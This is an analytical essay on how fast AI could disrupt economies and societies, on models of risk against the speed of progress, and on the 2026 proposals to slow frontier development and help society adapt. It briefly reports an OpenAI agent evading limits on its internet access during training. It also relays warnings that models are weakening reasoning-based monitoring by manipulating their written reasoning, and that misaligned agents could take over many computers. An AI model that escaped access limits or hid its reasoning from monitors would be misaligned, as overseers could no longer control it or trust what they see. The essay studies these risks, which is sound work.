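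Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and concluded that none of them clearly ruled out such growth. But they also thought that nobody should be very confident of it, partly because firms can't quickly obtain more land, energy and capital. A standard equation shows how much a fixed resource might matter:

Y = A K^(1−s) N^s

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is everything people can build more of (including AI workers), N is a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and s is that resource's share of costs. If s is 0.1, doubling K multiplies output by 2^0.9, or about 1.87. Output doubles if technology also improves by just 7%. In this case, the fixed resource slows growth a little but does not stop it.

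In the equation, producers can always manage with less land per unit of output. If they can't, the scarce resource limits output. For example, an economy that needed a fixed amount of electricity per unit of output could grow no faster than its power supply. China nearly doubled its electricity generation between 2010 and 2020, one of the fastest expansions in history, and this was growth of only about 6% a year. AI might reduce the electricity needed, or people might spend more on services that use little of it, so the true limit lies somewhere between these two cases, though nobody knows where.

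Experiments take time as well. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. But self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers had to make each version safe before they could send out more cars to collect data. The AI Futures Project objects that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and argues that if AI learned as efficiently from experience, the long wait would disappear.

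Even if software learned to drive faster, its owner would still have to prove that it was safe. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet of driverless cars is no worse than one death per 100 million miles, its owner would need about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about seven months. More intelligent software would not shorten this test, although a larger fleet or a trustworthy simulation would. A government could also accept weaker evidence, as it does when it licenses new drivers after a short test.

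These physical limits apply most strongly to economic growth, and therefore to any shock that depends on rebuilding farms, factories or transport. They limit destruction less reliably, because a cheap and simple method of causing catastrophic harm would need no new factories. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) accepts that science depends on observation, which can take a long time. He expects advanced AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones. But he worries that research may one day produce such a method, which he calls a "recipe for ruin", and that a small group could use it.

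Nobody has found a limit on how large the shocks could be, and experts can be wrong about what physics allows. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that, whatever an attacker has learned from AI, governments can still make a biological attack harder, for example by tracking access to dangerous materials.

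### Shocks that begin on screens

AI may improve much faster at programming and mathematics than at nursing or building houses. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common assumption that fully automated AI research would soon produce AI that surpasses people in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A company could train its models to do extremely well on tests of AI research without making them much better at anything the tests leave out.

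The same problem affects judgements about present systems. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar examination, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, while much of a lawyer's work is preparing documents that have no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easiest tasks to test are usually the least representative of professional work. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if AI could do a job as well as a person at the same cost, employers might keep the person because of regulation or slow adoption.

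If progress is narrow in this way, the first shock would be smaller, because fewer people would lose work at the same time and those who did could look for jobs in fields that AI had not yet reached. But the shock could still be large. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Many of these jobs depend on judgement or trust that no test captures, but the estimates are a rough guide to how much of the economy a purely digital shock might reach.

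A narrow ability can also have wide effects. Project Glasswing involved one skill, finding flaws in software, but banks, hospitals and water companies all use software. A program with no medical knowledge can stop a hospital from admitting patients. The harm from attacks therefore depends mainly on how many services rely on the field in which AI is strongest, whereas the harm to jobs depends mainly on how many other fields remain open to workers.

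### Faster defence and faster government

Faster AI also helps the people who have to respond to it. Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is fuzzers, earlier tools that find software flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, including criminals. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems and could test them more thoroughly.

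AI might defend individuals in a similar way. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on an interview podcast, including Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who considers the fear of catastrophe exaggerated. He expects people to have AI assistants that will block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted e-mail.

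Stronger defences would limit the size of a shock, and faster repairs would limit how long it lasted. But defences have failed before. In 2000 a 15-year-old Canadian knocked some of the world's largest shopping and search websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be in real danger unless somebody pays to protect them. Fuzzers found flaws but left the repairs to people. Open-source software has a backlog because the search for flaws has sped up much more than the repairs.

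Government has a similar problem. Suppose a planning decision takes 24 months, with six spent on officials' reading and writing and 18 on public consultation and appeals. If AI did all the reading and writing instantly, the decision would still take 18 months. Opponents could also use AI to send officials ten times as many objections. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes such contests in law and scientific research, where both sides become more productive and society gains little. It also notes that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

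Recovery matters as much as prevention, because a severe shock may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the route to an irreversible catastrophe into four separate steps. A failure must cause serious harm, the harm must spread, attempts to stop it must fail, and survivors must be unable to rebuild. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. If each step had a one in three chance of following from the one before, only about one failure in 80 would end in irreversible catastrophe.

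But this calculation can understate the risk, because the steps are not independent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. An attack that disabled the power grid might start a crisis and also prevent engineers from communicating during repairs. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could also begin without a disaster.

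### Rivals a few months behind

LeCun also argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the AI industry, so no company or country can keep a decisive advantage for long. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months for open models, which anyone can download and run. A president who planned to use superior AI against the courts would then have only a short time before the opposition had something similar.

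This limits how long one group's power can last, but as the example of two states showed, the same delay becomes a larger disadvantage when progress accelerates. The lag is also measured between models that companies have released. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and a company that kept its best model entirely to itself could be further ahead than outsiders realised. A rival with an equally good model may still lack the chips to run millions of copies of it.

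Anything that helps rivals catch up also helps criminals. If criminals obtain a comparable model after three months, many large companies will not yet have finished repairing their software. So although a short lag between the leader and its rivals makes it less likely that one group will dominate everyone else, it also makes it more likely that many groups will have a dangerous tool before anyone has a defence.

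LeCun sees this as a familiar contest in which countermeasures follow each breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control superhuman AI permanently, answers that a society can learn from an ordinary cyberattack but gets no second chance after extinction. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the present state of the technology and differ mainly over how quickly new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Across the podcast, disputes over jobs and human extinction also came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Evidence could in principle settle many of these disputes, although some of it might not arrive until the disaster happens.

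### Political resistance

People who expect to lose from a technology can try to stop it. American dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and won a six-year contract that limits automation in ports. Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even after it can speed up its own development. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the strength of the regulatory response as one of the main uncertainties about explosive growth. Such opposition makes a shock less likely and slows it down, even without a deliberate government policy of restraint.

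Residents have already delayed some of the data centres that AI needs, because they object to the noise, water use and cost of electricity. Data Center Watch, a project of the American security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in roughly the next three months. But a delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer who fails in one county can apply in another. AI companies also own enough chips already to run a new model very widely, so stopping new data centres would do more to slow long-term growth than to prevent a shock from better software.

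Resistance is strongest where people can see what threatens them and are already organised. A dockworker can see the crane that might replace him. The young Americans whom employers have stopped hiring for some office jobs have no workplace where they can strike, and many can't know whether AI was the reason. Protest may therefore come only after much of the damage is done. It can also add to the disorder, as it did when farm labourers attacked threshing machines in 1830.

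Competition further weakens this limit. A government that restricts AI at home may fear that a rival will gain an advantage, and firms can move some digital work abroad. Restrictions also have to survive repeated challenges, because a single defeat may be enough to let the technology spread. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and changes of policy later removed most of the restrictions.

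### Can a stored-up gap close suddenly?

Several of these limits slow the adoption of AI, which could make the early years calmer but a later shock worse. If laboratories keep improving AI while most workplaces barely change, the gap between what people could do with it and what they do with it will keep growing. Removing one obstacle might then release years of delayed change at once. This is similar to a hardware overhang, except that existing AI capabilities go unused instead of chips.

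Other technologies have also spread fast because people already had the equipment to use them. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the World Wide Web became a household name very quickly because many people already had computers, often connected to modems or office networks. Medical consultations by video are an even clearer case. Patients had been able to make video calls for years when American regulators relaxed the rules on paying for remote consultations in 2020 because of the pandemic. Remote visits under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to nearly 53 million in 2020.

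By August 2025, OpenAI had offered reasoning models, which spend longer working on a problem before they answer, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. That month it released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically. Within days, according to Sam Altman, daily use of reasoning models had risen to 7% among people who didn't pay and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the standard plan. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the early figure as evidence of slow diffusion. Diffusion was slow, but mainly because users had to select the models from a menu.

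An unused ability can produce a sudden shock only if nearly everything else people need to use it is already in place. Electricity did not meet this condition in 1900. Changing a rule could not have given factory owners immediate gains, because the gains depended on buildings and methods that did not yet exist.

The size of a shock also depends on how many obstacles hold AI back. Suppose AI could help with every task in an economy, but unreliability, legal liability and lack of access to company records each independently rule out half of the tasks. Firms can then use AI for an eighth of their tasks. Removing one obstacle raises this to a quarter, which is a large change but leaves most work as it was. If a single obstacle had ruled out the same seven eighths, removing it would let firms use AI for every task at once.

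The figures from August 2024 give a rough idea of how large the gap was then. The study estimated that AI use in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, so an hour with AI was about 25% more productive than one without. If every working hour had gained as much, productivity would have risen by 25%, equal to about eleven years of normal growth at 2% a year. The real gap was probably smaller, because people tend to use a tool first where it helps most. It has probably grown since, because the models have improved much faster than most firms have changed.

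To detect a dangerous gap between the possible and actual gains from AI before it closes, researchers could compare new firms, which have no old procedures to change, with established firms that use the same models. If the new firms produced several times as much per worker, the established ones would still have large gains to make. Researchers could also run trials that remove one obstacle at a time, for example by having an insurer cover the cost of AI's mistakes, and measure how much more work people then gave AI. If adoption jumped in unrelated industries within the same few months, that would suggest the same obstacle had been holding them all back. If even the firms that had changed most made only small gains, that would be evidence against such a gap.

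The study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang already resembles such a trial. AI removed much of the effort of writing code, but releases rose far less than coding activity, which suggests that another obstacle then held them back. On that evidence, the gap in programming would close in stages. But the tools in the study did only one part of the job. The AI Futures Project expects systems that fit into an office much as a new colleague does, which would mean that they could also test the program, answer the customer and deal with the legal department. Such a system could remove several obstacles at once, and the slow spread of earlier tools would have given employers little warning.

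## Should technology be slowed, or adaptation speeded up?

A society that can't keep up with its technology could slow the technology down, adapt faster, or both. Slowing down reduces the danger only if speed adds to it. If speed only makes the same dangers arrive sooner, slowing down only postpones them. And if the danger comes from the years people spend living with a hazardous technology, slowing down makes it worse by adding to those years.

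### Does speed add to the danger or bring it forward?

Suppose a society has to cover a fixed stretch of technological progress, D, at speed v. Let the risk of catastrophe in any one year be k·v^ζ. Here k is the yearly risk at ordinary speed (v = 1), and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the yearly risk depends on speed. The journey takes D/v years, so the risk added up over the whole journey is

total risk = k·v^ζ × D/v = k·D·v^(ζ−1)

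The table shows what happens if the society doubles its speed. At ordinary speed the journey takes 100 years and the risk is 0.1% a year, which adds up to 10%.

| ζ | Yearly risk at double speed | Length of journey | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50 years | 5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 50 years | 10% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 50 years | 20% |

If ζ is 0, the danger comes from possessing a technology. Nuclear-armed states could go to war in any year, so inventing a defence sooner means fewer years of risk. If ζ is 1, each new invention carries its own risk, however many others arrive at the same time. If ζ is 2, inventions make each other more dangerous, for example because a government has to handle two crises at once.

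*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, applies an equation of this kind to human extinction and equally permanent disasters. It distinguishes "state risk", which depends on the level of technology, from "transition risk", which depends on how fast that level changes. If there is only state risk, stopping progress is fatal in the long run. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, a society has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. If there is only transition risk, a complete stop is the safest course, even where slowing down would not help.

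Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes people willing to pay for safety. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly needs what they produce, while a rich one can afford to give some of that up. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as a society gets richer, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. If a society chooses its safety policy well and has already begun to limit risk, faster progress lowers total risk in their model whenever

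ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here β measures how sharply risk falls as people give up consumption, and γ, which is above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If both are 2, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 3. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one sacrifice protects against every danger at once. Testing sewage for new diseases works like that, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

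The assumption that policy will be good is doubtful, especially between rivals. In a 2019 forum discussion of the early draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries, however rich they are, may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. Policy could also become fixed too early. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by AI whose values people locked in before they realised that growth was raising the risk. The AI might underestimate the danger and do too little about it.

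The result that acceleration lowers state risk also holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together, an assumption that matters even more for the argument about adaptation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous, while separate safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows slowly enough, total risk stays finite and society may survive indefinitely, but if it grows too fast, total risk has no limit and catastrophe becomes certain. An AI boom that speeds up research but not lawmaking would resemble this example more than a balanced acceleration.

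A society probably faces both kinds of risk. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose state risk is 0.4% a year and transition risk is 0.1% a year at ordinary speed, with ζ equal to 2.

| Speed | State risk per unit of progress | Transition risk per unit of progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 1% | 1.04% |

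Here a society would be safest at twice its ordinary speed, but ten times the speed would double its risk. More generally, if risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, the safest growth rate is finite, but above zero as long as there is any state risk (later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). In the abstract of that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that the safest rate "may easily be high". Someone can therefore favour faster growth than today's and still fear an intelligence explosion.

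Nobody has measured ζ, and it may vary with speed. If societies are prone to rate-induced tipping, yearly risk could stay almost flat until progress approached a critical speed and then rise steeply. In that case, we could learn little about the risk at higher speeds from experience of growth at 2% a year.

### How fast should people adopt a dangerous technology?

Even if research can't be slowed, industries could wait before using new inventions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a new technology that raises growth in every industry but may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to stop using it. People learn about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

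In one numerical example, people initially think there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology by then can't stop using it. People's estimate of the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. The best plan in this example is to start with the least dangerous uses and speed up adoption as confidence grows. The technology should take about 40 years to reach every industry if it grows by 2.6% a year, but almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

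A technology that advances faster should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But in industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The model requires growth to stay below 4% a year, so it can't describe explosive growth, and it assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If small trials reveal problems sooner, some early use is worth the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. In that case, a society that adapts well can safely adopt technology faster.

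In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-written disinformation that seriously harms a democracy. A government could tax dangerous uses industry by industry, or ban the worst ones until experience has shown that the technology is fairly safe. The economist Joshua Gans argues that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Courts can judge harm that has already happened, without having to guess at it as regulators do. But this approach requires companies that can pay and courts that still work, so it is a weak remedy for the largest shocks.

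### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Many of the people who asked for a slower pace in 2026 were building the technology. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They said the world lacked the technical and political tools to control the pace of progress across the industry, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, took the letter as evidence that many employees expected automated research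 to accelerate soon and were afraid of the result.

Companies made short pauses of their own after the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run of one kind until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, and later shelved a model planned for release in October. These pauses show that a company can stop when it finds a specific fault, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a year because society was unprepared.

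In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a technical reason for going slower. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. This method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

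Six days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a fuller proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and added that progress would still seem fast. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

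The Anthropic CEO's plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check the training process as well as the finished model. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with other countries, including China. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk supported the call to slow down, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would give users more time, but it would not slow a feedback loop inside the companies, and it would widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders can do.

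In November the discussion moved towards legislation. Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that careful engineering deals with most problems with today's systems but may not be enough for far more capable ones. He also objected that Anthropic, in trying to set a good example, has to stay near the front of the race, which encourages others to race too.

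Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by asking Congress to pause advanced AI development. In September he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a government department to oversee AI. The statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang had not said whether Meta would slow down. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiated an agreement with China, so that society could adapt to the AI it already had.

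### What a slowdown could cost

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is that it would delay the benefits. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to about six million deaths that AI could have prevented. To save as many people alive today, that year would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about one in 1,400. A pause that cut the risk by a whole percentage point would save far more people than that, but if ζ is 1 and the pause brought no better safeguards, it would have no benefit to offset the deaths. Slowing research on new models need not delay every benefit, however, because hospitals and firms have yet to make full use of existing models.

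Rivals may also refuse to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather race whatever the others do, so only a penalty can stop it. But a company may prefer that everyone slow down and race only because it doesn't trust the others, in which case proof that they have slowed is enough. Evaluators inside each company could provide that proof, but they couldn't impose a penalty. Executives' statements suggest mistrust rather than a wish to race regardless, but their companies also profit from being ahead. Pachocki doubts that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate, but writes that OpenAI pursues automated research because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier.

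Building trust between countries will be harder. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The measures that might win Washington's support for a slowdown therefore make Beijing less likely to accept one. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a global pause, replies that extinction would affect China too, and that it is too early to give up on an agreement.

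A badly designed pause could create an overhang. If companies stop training but keep buying chips, they can move much faster when they start again. Suppose ζ is 2 and society has to cover two years' worth of progress in two years. At a steady speed, the total risk is 2k. If progress stops for the first year and then runs at double speed, the total is 4k. The pause would have to halve k, for example through better monitoring, to match the steady path's total risk. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far abilities can rise within a given period. Such a limit would also prevent a rapid catch-up after the pause.

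Finally, whoever can slow AI can abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could hold back every company except a favoured one. In 2026 the American government already had some power of this kind. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Published rules with clear conditions would be harder to abuse than case-by-case decisions, but they would give companies more time to find ways around them.

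### Who rejects the brake?

Donald Trump refused to support a slowdown, arguing that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" and that the only control the industry needs is a strong and smart president (quoted in Thornhill, *Going faster will only slow AI down*). His argument is about power between states, and it is strongest if a lead in AI lasts. It leaves out the risk that the winner can't control what it has built. Thornhill argues that rushing could even slow AI down, because a disaster might provoke public fury and much harsher rules.

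Others oppose a slowdown because they fear who would control it. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes a critic of Anthropic who would rather open up self-improving AI to as many people as possible than slow it down. The critic argues that if a leading company wanted to slow down, it would stop using its best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. That would reduce the leader's power, but it might not slow progress for long, since a rival could use the model to build a better one.

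Supporters of acceleration can also cite Trammell and Aschenbrenner, as the newsletter post *AI acceleration* does. The paper only partly supports their case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour broad technological progress in many circumstances, but they explicitly do not oppose regulating dangerous technologies, and they welcome growth partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, rejects the alarm for a different reason. She thinks superintelligence is not in prospect and that the danger comes from people who would use AI to rule others. If she is right, a pause on superintelligence would not protect anyone from surveillance with existing tools, and citizens would need better legal protection instead.

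### How to adapt faster

In the simple lag model, halving technology's growth rate helps a society as much as halving the society's delay in adapting. If technology doubles every four months and the delay is five years, either change raises adaptation from 9% to 16% of technology's level. The practical difference is that a country can shorten its own delay without its rivals' agreement.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Once one developer has shown that an ability is possible, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so controlling every developer becomes harder. They therefore recommended reducing the harm an ability does once it spreads, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them or repairing the damage. Against cyberattacks, for example, the police can deter criminals, and a hospital can fix its software and keep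 paper records and backups of its data in case an attack still succeeds.

In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposed using "adaptation buffers", the time between when a leading company first develops a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can get it. The lag between leading and open models, a rough estimate of this buffer, was about four months in a May 2026 study that Chan and colleagues cite. A repair can take three to five months to reach a large company's systems, so the present buffer is long enough for some companies and too short for others.

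| Situation | Buffer | A company that needs 3 months | A company that needs 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month lag | 4 months | 1 month to spare | 1 month late |
| Defenders also get the model 3 months before release | 7 months | 4 months to spare | 2 months to spare |
| All developers work twice as fast | 2 months | 1 month late | 3 months late |
| Only the leader slows, by 3 months | 1 month | 2 months late | 4 months late |

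The last row shows that slowing down can leave defenders less time to prepare. If the leader takes longer to build a model but open developers don't, defenders see the new ability later while criminals get it at the same time as before. This assumes that open developers make progress independently; if they learn mainly by copying the leader, they will slow down too. A company could instead build the model on schedule and give it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Pachocki thinks the need for defences is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, and that there is only a short time to secure critical systems.

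These figures are averages, and a criminal who steals the leading model or gets past its safeguards doesn't have to wait at all. A buffer of a few months is also too short to pass a major law or train a nurse, so a society has to start on its slowest defences before the dangerous ability exists.

This is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins. Their first priority is information. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AIs that do research. Independent inspectors could work inside the companies, as inspectors already do in American nuclear power stations. Governments would then have some warning and better estimates of the returns to research effort.

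Governments would also need tools they could use immediately. Chan and colleagues propose ways to pause particular research in a data centre, confine risky tests to isolated networks, and check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. Governments could share incident reports and rehearse a crisis between rival states. To help society adapt, they could write emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control, use AI to speed up their own work, and pay for better medical defences against engineered diseases. Because a government with better AI may become harder to resist, Chan and colleagues also want to limit how governments use AI and give citizens and independent groups timely access to capable systems.

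A government that prepares early may write bad rules or pay for plans it never uses. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative AI, accepts that acting too early can stifle innovation, but argues that building the capacity to govern is justified now under both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. Political institutions move slowly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello. Inspectors can't be hired and trained in the week they are needed, but if they are trained early, they can still wait for evidence before restricting anyone.

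People also have to use the extra time. In autumn 2026, maintainers were marking software flaws reported by Anthropic as fixed at a rate that would add only about 90 repairs to the public count in a year without new AI models. The count is incomplete, but a pause would do little for the volunteers who maintain open-source programs unless somebody paid them to work through the backlog.
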